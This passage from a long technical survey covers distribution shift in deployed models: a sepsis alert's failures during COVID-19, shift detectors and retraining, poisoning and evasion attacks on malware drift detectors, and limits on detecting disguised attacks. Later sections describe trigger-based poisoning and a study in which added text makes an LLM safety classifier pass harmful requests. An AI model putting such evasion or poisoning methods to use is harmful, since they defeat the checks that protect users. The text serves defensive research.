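But the model may never have worked well. *From Algorithm to Bedside* cites an external validation at a large academic centre, Michigan, in which the model missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis and raised alerts on 18% of all hospitalizations. Its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, was 0.63, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The validation used data from 2018 and 2019, before the pandemic, according to DHInsights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts*.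 *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies and found a similar AUROC of 0.65, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. False alarms were therefore routine long before April 2020, and a nurse who saw more of them that month could have been seeing the old error rate in a sicker population.

Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the alerts were right, so we can't tell from their counts which of these explanations is correct. The committee's diagnosis is plausible, but nobody has published the data that would confirm it.

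### Covariate shift, label shift and concept drift

Statisticians classify distribution shift by which part of the data has changed. Let X be the model's inputs, such as temperature, pulse and laboratory results, and Y the true answer, here whether the patient has bacterial sepsis.

- In covariate shift, as Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, define it, the distribution of inputs P(X) changes but P(Y | X), the probability of each answer given the input, does not. More patients have a fever, and a feverish patient is as likely to be septic as before.
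- In label shift, the frequency of the answers P(Y) changes but P(X | Y) does not. More patients are septic, and they look like the septic patients of earlier years.
- In concept drift, P(Y | X) changes. The same fever now points to a virus more often than to bacterial sepsis.

An imaginary alarm goes off for every patient with a fever. Of 1,000 patients, 40 are septic. Fever occurs in 80% of the septic patients and 5% of the others, so there are 32 + 48 = 80 alarms. The table shows three ways the number of alarms could rise to 200.

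| Situation | Alarms per 1,000 patients | Septic patients among them | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80 | 32 | 40% |
| Covariate shift | 200 | 80 | 40% |
| Label shift (200 patients are now septic) | 200 | 160 | 80% |
| Concept drift (120 extra fevers from a virus) | 200 | 32 | 16% |

The share of patients with an alarm rises from 8% to 20% in every case, much as it did in the 24 hospitals. Someone without the diagnoses sees the same increase whether the alarm has become twice as reliable or less than half as reliable. Concept drift can also happen without any change in the inputs, for instance if the share of patients with a fever stays at 8% but fewer of them have bacterial infections.

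Checking more variables helps somewhat, because under label shift the new patients should resemble earlier septic patients in their blood tests as well as their temperature. But this inference assumes that P(X | Y) has stayed the same, which nobody can check without diagnoses.

The classification also depends on what counts as sepsis. If 28% of the 120 extra patients had viral sepsis and the hospital counted it, 66 of the 200 alarms would be correct, or 33% instead of 16%, and most of the apparent concept drift would disappear. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) applied three standard definitions to the same 198,494 hospital encounters. The proportion with sepsis ranged from 1.2% to 2.9%, a more than twofold difference, and the same model's AUROC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94.

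A change in medical practice can alter P(Y | X) even without a new disease. *The Need to Prioritize Model-Updating Processes in Clinical Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* gives the example of a model that has learned to associate lactate test orders with sepsis, because doctors order the test when they suspect sepsis. If a new policy requires the test more often, an order becomes weaker evidence of sepsis.

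### How a shift detector works

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018), the standard benchmark study, compared ways of detecting a shift when the new data have no labels (the true answers). Most of the methods use a two-sample test, which calculates how often chance would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one if both samples came from the same distribution. The test compares two whole batches, unlike the sequential alarms in the previous section.

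The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of two samples. The sepsis model issued an alert at a score of 6 or more, so the share of patients whose highest score of the day was below 6 fell from about 91% to 79%. The largest gap was therefore at least 11 percentage points. With 10,159 patients on one day and 6,634 on the other, a gap of more than about 2 points is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The test would easily have detected the change under any of the three explanations.

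A patient's record contains many variables. Testing 91 of them separately at the 5% level would produce four or five false alarms on average when nothing has changed. A cautious user therefore divides the 5% by 91, but may then miss real changes. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all the variables together. It adds the average similarity between pairs of old records to the average similarity between pairs of new records, then subtracts twice the average similarity between old and new records. The result is close to zero if the two samples are alike.

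A simpler option is to test the prediction model's outputs instead of its inputs. In experiments by Rabanser and colleagues on artificially altered images of handwritten digits and small photographs, two-sample tests on a trained classifier's outputs performed best. However, many different inputs lead to the same output, so a shift in the inputs can in principle leave the outputs unchanged. Rabanser and colleagues expect this to be very rare unless someone causes it deliberately, and they do not offer the method as a defence against attackers.

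Another approach trains a second classifier to tell old records from new ones:

1. Label every record "old" or "new" and divide both groups in half.
2. Train the classifier on one half of each group.
3. Let it guess the labels of the remaining records.
4. Report a shift if it guesses right significantly more often than the 50% expected by chance.

With 1,000 remaining records, half old and half new, any accuracy above about 53% is significant. In the fever example, a classifier that labels every feverish patient "new" is right 56% of the time. The detector therefore reports a shift even though the two groups overlap heavily. With a larger sample, even smaller differences would be significant.

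This classifier has the advantage of ranking the records by how new they look. Rabanser and colleagues propose getting true labels for the newest-looking cases and checking the prediction model on those. If the model does badly on them, the shift is probably harmful, but if it does well, the change in the data hardly affects the predictions.

For the imaginary alarm, the cases that look newest are the patients with fever. If doctors reviewed 50 of their charts, they would expect to find about 20 cases of sepsis after a covariate shift, 40 after a label shift and 8 after concept drift, give or take three or four. They could therefore tell the three changes apart with 50 diagnoses, but not with thousands of unlabelled records. They should compare the share with sepsis to the 40% among earlier patients with fever, because 60% of the alarms in this group were already false. They should also review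 some patients who didn't set off the alarm, because any cases it missed will be among them.

### Results from seven hospitals

In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) tested shift detectors on hospital records, a more demanding test than altered photographs. They used data on 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals and a neural network that predicted death in hospital within two weeks. They compared several detectors on artificial shifts and chose MMD applied to the network's outputs, which supports the main finding of 2018. They then used this detector on real shifts.

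At one hospital, the detector flagged shifts in how many tests were run for BNP (a marker of heart failure) and D-dimer (a marker of blood clots). Both shifts were harmful, with the AUROC falling by 0.12 among patients with respiratory disease. Two other hospitals had switched to a more sensitive test for troponin, a sign of heart damage, but the detector found no shift. Finlayson and colleagues list this switch as a cause of dataset shift because it changes how doctors should interpret a detectable troponin level. Either the change had little effect on the network's predictions, or a test on its outputs could not reveal the damage.

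Subasri and colleagues detected no shift from COVID-19 when they compared the whole pandemic period with earlier years. When they used a moving 14-day window, they detected a shift in April 2020, during the first wave. Pooling several months had diluted it. A hospital therefore has to choose the length of the window as well as the test. A short window contains fewer patients, which makes small shifts harder to detect.

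### Detection as a trigger for retraining

The detector could be connected to the training program to retrain the model whenever its data change. The best evidence for doing so also comes from Toronto. Subasri and colleagues replayed the data from March 2019 to August 2020 and found that updating the network after each detected shift gave better predictions than leaving it alone or updating it at fixed intervals.

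The researchers report an AUROC gain of 0.44 over the unchanged network during the pandemic, which is hard to believe. An AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the unchanged network must have scored 0.56 or less, yet it scored between 0.75 and 0.87 in the five diagnostic groups with figures in the text. The improvement itself is more credible than its reported size. The researchers also compared many settings on past data, including the detection threshold and the amount of recent data to train on, and found that longer training made the network overfit and forget what it had learned earlier. A hospital in March 2020 would have had to choose these settings in advance. *Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift* likewise notes that nobody could foresee how far the data would change, so models could be adjusted only in retrospect.

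The main objection is that a detector flags a difference without identifying its cause, and different causes call for different responses. The examples below come from the sepsis case, Finlayson and colleagues, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025).

| Cause of the shift | Suitable response |
|---|---|
| Cancelled surgery leaves sicker patients in the beds | Perhaps none, or a higher alert threshold |
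| The disease becomes more common | Recalibrate the predicted risks |
| A virus causes fever without bacterial sepsis | Suspend the alerts, then retrain once there are enough diagnoses |
| A software module supplies Celsius where the system expects Fahrenheit | Correct the software |

Retraining would be worst in the last case, because the model would learn to work with the faulty temperatures, and repairing the software later would cause a second shift. Deliberately induced drift, which the next section covers, makes automatic retraining even riskier.

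Retraining also needs labels, which arrive late. In the Toronto replay, the best results came from training on the previous 60 days, to allow for delays in recording outcomes. Michigan paused its alerts within four weeks of the first case, before 60 days of pandemic data were available. Sepsis labels can also be unreliable, because the usual research definition infers a suspected infection from orders for cultures and antibiotics. An alert can prompt those orders, so the model may influence the labels it later learns from. Doctors who gave antibiotics to COVID-19 patients as a precaution could also have affected the labels.

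Adapting a model without labels would avoid the delay, but it has not helped much with sepsis. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* applied a model trained on intensive-care data from 2008–2010 to patients from 2017–2019. Per 100 patients, the model missed one more case of sepsis and raised seven more false alarms than in its original period. Adding 1,500 unlabelled recent records to training data from 2008–2016 left the number of missed cases about the same.

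### Abstaining, switching off and adapting on evidence

A system can abstain, or withhold a prediction, when the risk of error is too high. Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SHIFT-JEV* on small language models that choose from a list of options, for example to route a customer's message. Their program estimates the risk of error for each decision and answers only if that risk is below a threshold. To set the threshold, it tests candidates on labelled data, from strict to permissive, and stops at the first one for which it can't show with 90% confidence that the error rate is below the target.

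The error rate exceeded its 10% target in 3 to 5 of 27 tests under shift. With thresholds on the model's own highest probability, certified in the same way, it exceeded the target in 5 to 15. The guarantee holds only for data like those used to set the threshold, and Saeed and colleagues state that no guarantee is possible for unseen shifts. COVID-19 was an unseen shift for every hospital. An alarm that abstains must also show that it is abstaining, or staff will take the lack of an alert as reassurance.

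Switching off the alarm requires no theory about the cause, and it can be right even if the model is as accurate as ever. As with the tank's relief valve in the first section, the decision depends on benefits and harms as well as probabilities. When 7% of alerts are correct, there are about 13 false alerts for every true one, so the alarm is worth having only if a true alert does more than 13 times as much good as a false one does harm. At 14%, the ratio is about six. A false alert does more harm when nurses are scarce, as they were in April 2020. Less is lost by switching off if the model misses most cases anyway, as Michigan's did. These are better reasons for the committee's decision than the claim that the alerts had become spurious.

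A hospital can turn off the alerts but keep the model calculating scores in the background. The hospital can then compare those scores with later diagnoses to judge whether the model is fit to use again and whether a replacement would be better.

Saeed and colleagues require such evidence for every update. Their program trains a candidate model on labelled data from the new conditions and compares it with the current model on examples kept out of training. It accepts the candidate only if a sign test gives p < 0.10 and accuracy on earlier data falls by no more than 5 percentage points. For instance, if there are 17 examples that only one of the two models gets right, the candidate must be right on at least 12 of them to pass the sign test.

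This caution can reduce accuracy. With a model of 0.6 billion parameters, the program reached 70.5% accuracy, ahead of every rival method, but with a model of 4 billion parameters it finished 0.4 to 1.4 points behind them because the gate rejected updates that would have helped. Saeed and colleagues conclude that the gate mainly blocks useless updates and that most of the improvement comes from the training method, which mixes in old examples. Their tests involved no patients, but a hospital that can't easily undo a bad update has more reason than most users to accept a small loss of accuracy for this protection.

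The sepsis model and its replacement have been compared in this way. Epic released the second version in 2022, and hospitals can tune it to their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated it in 227,091 encounters at four health systems. All four, including Michigan, had used the first version for live alerts until then, so the 2020 pause had ended at some point. The old version kept running silently, so both versions could be scored on the same patients.

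| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC across the four systems | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Correct alerts when the threshold catches 60% of sepsis cases | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The new version did better at every site, though most of its alerts were still false. The score threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 in Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a threshold that suits one hospital may be badly wrong for another.

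### How hospitals and regulators monitor deployed models

Finlayson and colleagues recommend that each hospital have a committee to track changes in equipment, software, patients and practice, and that clinicians have an easy way to report predictions that conflict with their judgement. For unexpected events such as a new disease, they advise temporarily deactivating the system or retraining it, depending on the cause. Hodge and colleagues describe a similar step for autonomous machines, in which the operator decides before deployment how to respond to a monitor's alert, assess its impact and correct the problem.

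At Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group, Dutta and colleagues ran the second version silently for almost six months in 2024 before considering it for clinical use. They calculated its accuracy for each week and found no drift. But hospitals commonly adopt sepsis tools without validating them on their own patients. According to Epic, more than 100 organizations were still using the first version in August 2025.

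The formal duty to monitor depends on the jurisdiction. The European Union's Medical Device Regulation places it on the manufacturer, according to *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*. In that study, shift detectors worked well in simulations on eye images, but the paper recommends testing them on past shifts from a deployed product before relying on them. In the United States, Epic's tool had not needed review by the Food and Drug Administration, and no formal system tracked its performance across hospitals, according to an older account, Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*. Subasri and colleagues found in 2025 that the rules did not clearly define which parts of a model may change if it keeps learning after approval.

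## Malware detectors whose attackers imitate natural change

Malware writers study the programs that block their software, so some of the change in the files a detector examines is deliberate, whereas patients don't alter their symptoms to mislead a sepsis model.

A malware classifier labels a file as malicious or benign from features such as its size and the functions it calls. It learns from examples instead of matching the signatures of known files, so it can catch new malware. But malicious and ordinary software both change, and these classifiers soon go out of date, as Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) point out in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*. Operators can therefore add a drift detector, which picks out the files least like the training data. Analysts inspect as many of those files as they have time for, and the operator uses the inspected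 files to retrain both the classifier and the drift detector.

Retraining lets an attacker corrupt the classifier, because operators collect recent files from shared platforms to which anyone can upload, and they receive too many to examine closely. An attacker can poison the next version of the classifier by uploading files that teach it something false. He can also alter a malicious file until the current version classifies it as harmless, which security researchers call evasion. Either way, the drift detector may still send his malware to an analyst. Earlier research had attacked malware classifiers, but Yang and colleagues knew of no previous attack on a malware drift detector.

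### How two drift detectors rank files

Yang and colleagues tested two published detectors, CADE and Transcendent. CADE uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each file's features into a few numbers and learns to reconstruct the features from them. Its training also draws files of the same class together and pushes benign and malicious files apart. For each class, CADE finds the centre of the training files and their median distance from it, m. A new file at distance d from the centre gets the anomaly score

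|d − m| / (b × m),

where b is a constant. The file's drift score is the lower of its two anomaly scores, so it is high only if the file resembles neither class.

Transcendent instead measures how far a file lies from the boundary between the classes. If the classifier calls a file benign, the file's credibility is the share of benign training files that lie no further inside the benign side than it does. Its confidence is one minus the corresponding share for malicious files. Transcendent multiplies the two, and a low product indicates drift. For example, shares of 60% and 10% give 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, while shares of 5% and 2% give 0.05 × 0.98, or about 0.05.

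A file can be well within the benign side of the decision boundary yet far from any real benign file. CADE ranks such a file as drifted because it is far from the benign centre, whereas Transcendent may rank it as typical because it is far from the boundary.

### Attacks on the classifier and the drift detector together

The experiments used Windows programs from the Bodmas collection and Android apps from Androzoo. Yang and colleagues trained the models on older files, then ranked by drift the files that appeared two months after the training period. Analysts could inspect the 500 most drifted files of each type, which made up 8% of that month's Windows programs and 12% of its Android apps. An attack succeeded only if the classifier labelled a malicious file benign and the file ranked as less drifted than the 500th on the list. That month's files set the cut-off, so when benign software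 has changed more, an attacker can alter a file more without an analyst seeing it.

The simulated attacker knew 10% of the training files but had no access to the operator's models, so he practised on his own substitute models. He could not falsify labels. He could add features to a file but not remove them, because removal might break the program. In the Windows data, only 17 of 2,381 features were safe to change.

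Larger alterations worked better against the classifier alone. When attackers used a substitute classifier, the evasion rate rose with the permitted change, from 78% to 100% for malicious Windows programs and from 72% to 99% for malicious Android apps. Against the classifier and CADE together, larger alterations could be less successful, because they gave the files patterns that no training file had, and CADE's autoencoder placed those files far from the benign centre.

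Transcendent offered less protection against large alterations, for the reason given above. On the Windows data, it did much worse when it measured distances inside a network of the same type as the classifier than inside an autoencoder. Yang and colleagues explain that a classifier's inner layers are not trained to keep benign and malicious files far apart, so an attacker can more easily move a file from one group to the other. A detector that represents files the same way as the classifier is therefore a poor independent check on it.

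The poisoning attack planted benign files that contained a hidden pattern, so that the retrained classifier would pass any malware with the same pattern. One hundred planted files, about 0.3% of the Windows training set, got 87% to 100% of such malware past the classifier. Planting more files could make the attack less successful at evading both the classifier and the drift detector at once. An autoencoder has to tell the planted files apart to reconstruct them. There is little room to do this near the benign centre, so it learns to put files with the pattern elsewhere. In one Windows test with a small autoencoder, the average distance of files with the pattern from the benign centre rose from 1.15 to 2.33 when the number of planted files rose from 100 to 1,000. A larger autoencoder showed no such increase on the same data.

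Some of the assumptions favoured the attacker, since he supplied every file added at retraining. But he tuned each attack to either a substitute classifier or a substitute autoencoder, never both. The drops in attack success may therefore disappear against an attacker who plans for both components, so an operator shouldn't count on them.

### False drift in a data stream

These attackers tried to keep their malware below the detector's cut-off, but another attacker might want to set the detector off. That attacker could feed it false data that simulate a change in the source, which Korycki and Krawczyk (2020) call adversarial concept drift in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*. They distinguish two kinds of poisoning.

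In instance-based poisoning, the attacker corrupts individual observations, for instance by mislabeling them. Korycki and Krawczyk expect this not to cause a false alarm, but it can slow or exaggerate the system's adaptation to a real change. Outlier filters catch some of the corrupted observations if there are few of them.

In concept-based poisoning, the planted observations agree with one another, as observations from a real new regime would, so outlier filters let them through. During a stable period they cause a false alarm, and the system discards a good model and learns a false one. During a real change they pull the system toward a second, contradictory pattern, which can delay or cancel its adaptation. They can also take up the time of the analysts who label data, even when the analysts correctly recognize them as planted.

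Korycki and Krawczyk built a drift detector to resist both instance-based and concept-based poisoning. A small neural network learns to reconstruct recent observations and their labels. The detector reports drift when the trend in the network's reconstruction errors no longer helps to predict the trend in the next batch. One safeguard reduces the influence of extreme observations on the network's training, and another switches off inputs that look corrupted. The first helped more against instance-based poisoning and the second more against concept-based poisoning.

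The paper compares its new detector with five established ones on 12 data streams, each with at least a million observations. The new detector did best under both kinds of poisoning. When the stream contained many false concepts, the classifiers that relied on the established detectors did worse than random guessing. The published scores for loss of robustness are hard to interpret, because higher values are worse under the paper's formula, yet the new detector has the highest values. The ranking is also based on the classifiers' accuracy, which is a clearer measure.

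The simulated attacks were mild by later standards. The experimenters simulated instance-based poisoning by flipping 5% to 25% of the labels at random, which is the same as adding noise. Each false concept lasted 250 observations, so even 100 of them made up no more than 2.5% of a stream. Korycki and Krawczyk justify this by assuming that real drift becomes more common as a stream continues, while attacks come and go and make up a small share of the data. An attacker who knows about this assumption can violate it by planting data steadily.

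### Moving the norm in small steps

In 2009, Rubinstein and colleagues studied a patient attacker who imitated natural change to evade a program that monitored a large computer network. The program learned the network's normal traffic and raised an alarm at departures from it. Because normal traffic changes, the program regularly relearned the norm from recent data. The attacker added a little extra traffic at a time, never enough to raise an alarm, and the program included it in the next norm. When the attacker later launched the planned attack, its traffic no longer looked abnormal.

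Suppose the baseline for the sensor in the first section moves 5% of the way toward each new reading, and the alarm goes off when a reading is more than 4 above the baseline. An attacker who controls the sensor can keep every reading 3 above the current baseline. Each reading then raises the baseline by 0.15, so after 100 readings it has risen from 0 to 15 without setting off the alarm.

A CUSUM alarm, which adds up small deviations, would catch the attacker within a few readings. But with the settings used earlier, its sum grows only when readings exceed the baseline by more than 0.5. If the attacker stays at exactly 0.5 above the baseline, the baseline still reaches 15, but after 600 readings instead of 100. Comparing readings with a fixed baseline would reveal the total movement, but it would also raise an alarm at any natural drift of the same size.

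### The total-variation limit

How well any test can separate an attack from an honest change depends on how much the data differ between the two cases. Let P be the distribution of the data under honest change, and Q the distribution under attack. Their total variation distance, TV(P, Q), is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

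A test declares an attack whenever the data fall in some set A. It raises a false alarm with probability P(A), and it misses an attack with probability 1 − Q(A). The two error rates add up to 1 − [Q(A) − P(A)]. The difference in brackets can't be larger than the total variation distance, so

false-alarm rate + miss rate ≥ 1 − TV(P, Q).

This holds for every test on those data, however sophisticated.

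| Total variation distance | Lowest possible sum of the error rates | Lowest miss rate with 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 45% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 85% |
| 0 | 1 | 95% |

In the last row, the test does no better than declaring an attack at random 5% of the time. This row applies to the attacker in the first section who picks a level at random and copies the sensor's normal scatter, no matter how many readings he sends.

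Longer records help detect imperfect imitations, but only gradually. For independent observations, the distance between two records of length n is at most n times the distance for a single observation. If each planted file differs from honest new files by 0.001, a test on 100 files must detect a distance of at most 0.1.

How closely a malware author can imitate natural change depends on his goal. If he wants to evade detection, his file must remain malicious, which restricts his choices, as with the 17 features in the Windows data. An attacker who wants to poison the training data can plant working benign programs with correct labels, which may be very hard to distinguish from honest uploads.

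The limit applies to the data the test uses, so the defender can do better by adding evidence the attacker does not control. For the second gauge in the first section, which reads about 5 after a real change and about 0 under an attack, the distance is about 0.99, so the error rates can sum to as little as 0.01. If the attacker has a one in ten chance of controlling that gauge too, the lowest possible sum rises to 0.11.

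### Trusted clean data

One source of extra evidence is a dataset that the operator knows to be clean. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses one to detect adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. It compares each batch of incoming images with the clean set using a two-sample test.

Earlier programs of this type used maximum mean discrepancy, the measure that worked best in the Toronto hospitals. Zhou and colleagues found that it detected 91% of batches of 100 adversarial images, but only 59% of batches of 20. They replaced it with two measures designed to detect the traces that adversarial changes leave in the classifier's inner layers. One compares how widely the images are spread out in those layers, and the other compares how much their positions change when the program adds a little random noise. Together, the two measures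 detected nearly every batch of 10 images when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 4 of 255 brightness levels.

Zhou and colleagues state that their test checks for a difference from the clean data and that an honest shift may also trigger it. In an experiment with one such shift, the two measures still separated the honest batches from the adversarial ones very well. This is consistent with the total-variation limit because the experiment assumed an attacker who makes small changes to push images across a classifier's decision boundary, and those changes leave traces that the honest shift lacked. An attacker who sends unaltered images from an unusual but plausible source would not leave those traces.

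*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues, 2025) proves a stronger result about poisoning. It considers triggers, hidden patterns like the one in the malware study, and compares a model trained on trusted data with one trained on suspect data. For a given input, each model produces the set of labels it can't rule out at a chosen error level, ε. If a trigger works, the poisoned model's set contains only the attacker's label and the clean model's set excludes it, so the two sets don't overlap. With two independent clean data sets, the probability of no overlap is at most 1 − (1 − ε)², or about 10% if ε is 0.05. An attack that works reliably must therefore produce a mismatch that is rare between clean data sets.

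Ordinary accuracy checks don't have this advantage. Esfandiari and colleagues cite attacks that succeeded about 98% of the time after changing 0.1% of a data set. Many such attacks leave a model's accuracy on normal inputs intact. On two image collections, their test's error rates were within about 1.2 percentage points of those of the best earlier defence, which had no proof.

The theorem distinguishes poisoned data from clean data, but not from data that has changed naturally. If a feature that used to indicate malware becomes common in ordinary programs, the old and new models can also produce sets with no label in common. The theorem also covers only attackers who alter items already in the data set, whereas uploading to a malware platform adds new ones.

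Any clean reference set eventually goes out of date. Comparing files that analysts verified in 2019 with files from 2026 can show that they differ, but not why. The operator needs a steady supply of recent files from a source the attacker can't reach. Analysts could provide one by thoroughly examining a random sample of new files. A small sample is enough for a rough check, as the 50 charts were in the sepsis example, but it may miss the attacker's files if he plants only a few.

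### Provenance

Provenance records can distinguish two files with identical contents. For example, if the apparent change comes only from accounts created last week, the age of the accounts gives the operator a reason, absent from the files themselves, to suspect an attack. For the limit, this means that adding provenance to the data can increase the total variation distance but never reduce it.

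The records are useful only if the attacker can't forge them. Esfandiari and colleagues recommend signed and authenticated models, but point out that standard security procedures don't cover insiders or people who use someone else's credentials. A genuine record may also be misleading. They mention an attack on data sets built from snapshots of Wikipedia, in which someone edits pages just before a scheduled snapshot so that volunteers have no time to remove the edits. The provenance is still correct, since the text did come from Wikipedia. Waiting before using new contributions gives reviewers more time, but also delays adaptation to legitimate changes.

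### Limits on each contributor's influence

The operator can also limit the damage without deciding who is honest. Suppose 100 contributors report a level whose true value is 0, and each round the system moves its baseline by the average deviation of their reports from that baseline. The system counts any deviation of more than 4 as 4, which limits each contributor's influence. An attacker controls some of the contributors and always has them report a very high level. Ignoring random scatter, the baseline settles where the honest reports pull it down as much as the false ones pull it up.

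| Accounts the attacker controls | Where the baseline settles |
|---|---|
| 5 of 100 | 0.2 |
| 20 of 100 | 1.0 |
| 40 of 100 | 2.7 |
| More than 50 of 100 | It keeps rising |

With a single source, the patient attacker could move the baseline as far as he liked. Here he would have to control most of the accounts, because the honest contributors keep pulling it back. Making new accounts hard to open is therefore an important part of the defence, since a limit per account does little to restrain an attacker who can open as many as he wants.

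This also slows learning, so a real jump of 20 would take five rounds to absorb instead of one. The same trade-off occurs in neural networks. *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) discusses gradient clipping, which caps how far a batch of data can move a model in one training step. Clipping reduces the effect of poisoning but slows training, and an attacker can get around it with many samples that each have a small effect. Differentially private training, which bounds the influence of every example, also weakens poisoning, but Esfandiari and colleagues note that models trained this way currently perform worse.

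### A second model that the attacker did not target

An attacker who tunes an input to one model may make it look strange to another. Leong (2026) tested this in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, using safety classifiers, which screen requests to a language model and score them from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe). The attack added text to harmful requests to make a classifier based on the DeBERTa model score them as safe, and it succeeded on 22 examples.

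Leong mixed these examples into streams of ordinary requests and monitored the distribution of each classifier's scores. DeBERTa gave the examples scores of about 0.01, the same as for ordinary requests, and its monitor detected them in 2 of 40 runs. Llama Guard, which the attack had not targeted, gave them an average score of 0.78, compared with 0.05 for ordinary requests, and its monitor raised an alarm in 14 of 40 runs.

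The evidence is thin. All 40 runs reused the same 22 examples, so the 14 alarms are not independent. The program also truncated long requests, which removed the added text from four examples. Even the untargeted classifier's monitor missed the attack in most runs. Leong therefore presents the result as an observation about these classifiers, not an estimate of a detection rate.

Comparing the two classifiers' scores on each request worked better than monitoring the distribution of either one's scores. Of 49 attacked requests that DeBERTa scored as safe, Llama Guard flagged 37, and another classifier flagged 46. The language model gpt-4o-mini flagged 41 and wrongly flagged 7 of 1,000 harmless requests.

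Ordinary variety can still trigger false alarms in monitors of the score distribution. When Leong tested DeBERTa's monitor on a mixture of harmless material that included code and creative writing, its false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating it on similar material reduced the rate to 2.6%, but recalibrating requires examples of the kinds of material to expect.

The protection also depends on the attacker ignoring the second model. In another of Leong's experiments, an attacker with full access to two related models tuned his inputs to both, and both models gave 11 of the 20 requests scores below 0.5. In a further experiment with such an attacker, one pair of models blocked 70% of the attacks, but another pair blocked only 30%.

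An earlier version of the same model can sometimes serve as the second model. Zhu and colleagues studied an attacker who tunes each poisoned image to the current state of a model that is learning from a stream. They compared the current model's output for each new image with that of an earlier version. As they went further back, the disagreement grew much more for poisoned images than for clean ones, and more than for images from a different data set, which stood in for natural shift. The comparison therefore separated poisoning from natural shift for this attacker. Poisoned images that were not tuned to the current model might not show this pattern.

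A second model also needs separate training data to guard against poisoning. Two malware classifiers that learn from the same uploads take in the same planted files and may agree on the wrong answer. A version saved before the uploads arrived is safe from them, but it will also disagree with the current model about software that has legitimately changed since then.

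## Choosing well when payoffs may be corrupted or changed

If an attacker imitates honest change closely enough, no test on the same data can reliably detect the attack. A system might still choose well without knowing the cause. Researchers study this with the multi-armed bandit, a problem in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only the payoff of that option. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, give the example of a platform that chooses which ad to show and earns money when someone clicks on it. A competitor's bots can make searches that trigger an ad and then never click, making the ad look unpopular. The platform would see the same fall in clicks if people had lost interest in the product.

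### Regret and its known bounds

Regret is the total payoff of a benchmark minus the learner's total payoff. Static regret uses the single option that would have earned the most if picked in every round as the benchmark. Dynamic regret uses the best option in each round. If a learner earned 650, the best single option would have earned 700, and picking the best option in each round would have earned 780, the learner's static regret is 50 and its dynamic regret is 130.

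The table shows how fast regret must grow under four assumptions about the payoffs. T is the number of rounds and K the number of options. An option's gap, Δ, is the best option's average payoff minus its own, and the sums run over all inferior options. C, the total corruption, is the sum over rounds of the largest change made to any option's payoff in that round. L is the number of stable stretches, so a single change gives L = 2.

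| Payoffs | Benchmark | Regret grows like | 1,000 rounds | 1 million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, with fixed averages | Best single option | Σ log T / Δ | 23 | 46 |
| Adversarial (no assumption at all) | Best single option | √(KT) | 45 | 1,414 |
| Random, with total corruption C | Best single option | Σ log T / Δ + C | 23 + C | 46 + C |
| Random, with L stable stretches | Best option in each round | √(LKT) | 63 | 2,000 |

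The figures are for two options with a gap of 0.3, and the last row also includes one change. All the figures leave out constant factors, and the last row leaves out logarithmic factors too, so they show rates of growth rather than actual losses.

The logarithm in the first row comes from ruling out inferior options. To be confident that an option is inferior, the learner has to try it roughly log T / Δ² times. Each try loses Δ on average, so the total loss is roughly log T / Δ. The square root comes from gaps too small to detect. With K options and T rounds, a learner can easily miss a gap of about √(K/T), and losing that much in every round adds up to about √(KT).

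### One algorithm for random and adversarial payoffs

*The best of both worlds* (Bubeck and Slivkins, 2012) pointed out that each standard algorithm suits only one of the first two rows. UCB1, which picks the option with the highest plausible average, achieves logarithmic regret on random payoffs, but an adversary can make its regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Exp3, which never stops randomizing, is safe against an adversary, but its original version has square-root regret even when the payoffs are random.

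They combined the two in an algorithm called SAO. With two options, it works as follows:

1. Pick between the options at random until one has a clearly higher average.
2. Mostly pick that option, but keep trying the other with a probability that shrinks over time.
3. After each round, check that the leader is still ahead by about the same margin and that two different estimates of each option's average agree.
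4. If a check fails, switch permanently to a version of Exp3.

SAO matches both rates up to logarithmic factors, but it does make a diagnosis. It tests whether the payoffs are random, and it can't reverse a wrong conclusion. Bubeck and Slivkins call it only "a theoretical proof of concept".

Zimmert and Seldin (2018), in *Tsallis-INF*, removed the test. Their algorithm works with losses, which are 1 minus the payoff, and repeats three steps:

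1. In round t, calculate for each option the probability t / (Z − x)², where Z is the option's estimated total loss so far and x is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one.
2. Pick an option at random with these probabilities.
3. Divide the observed loss by the probability of the option picked, and add the result to that option's total.

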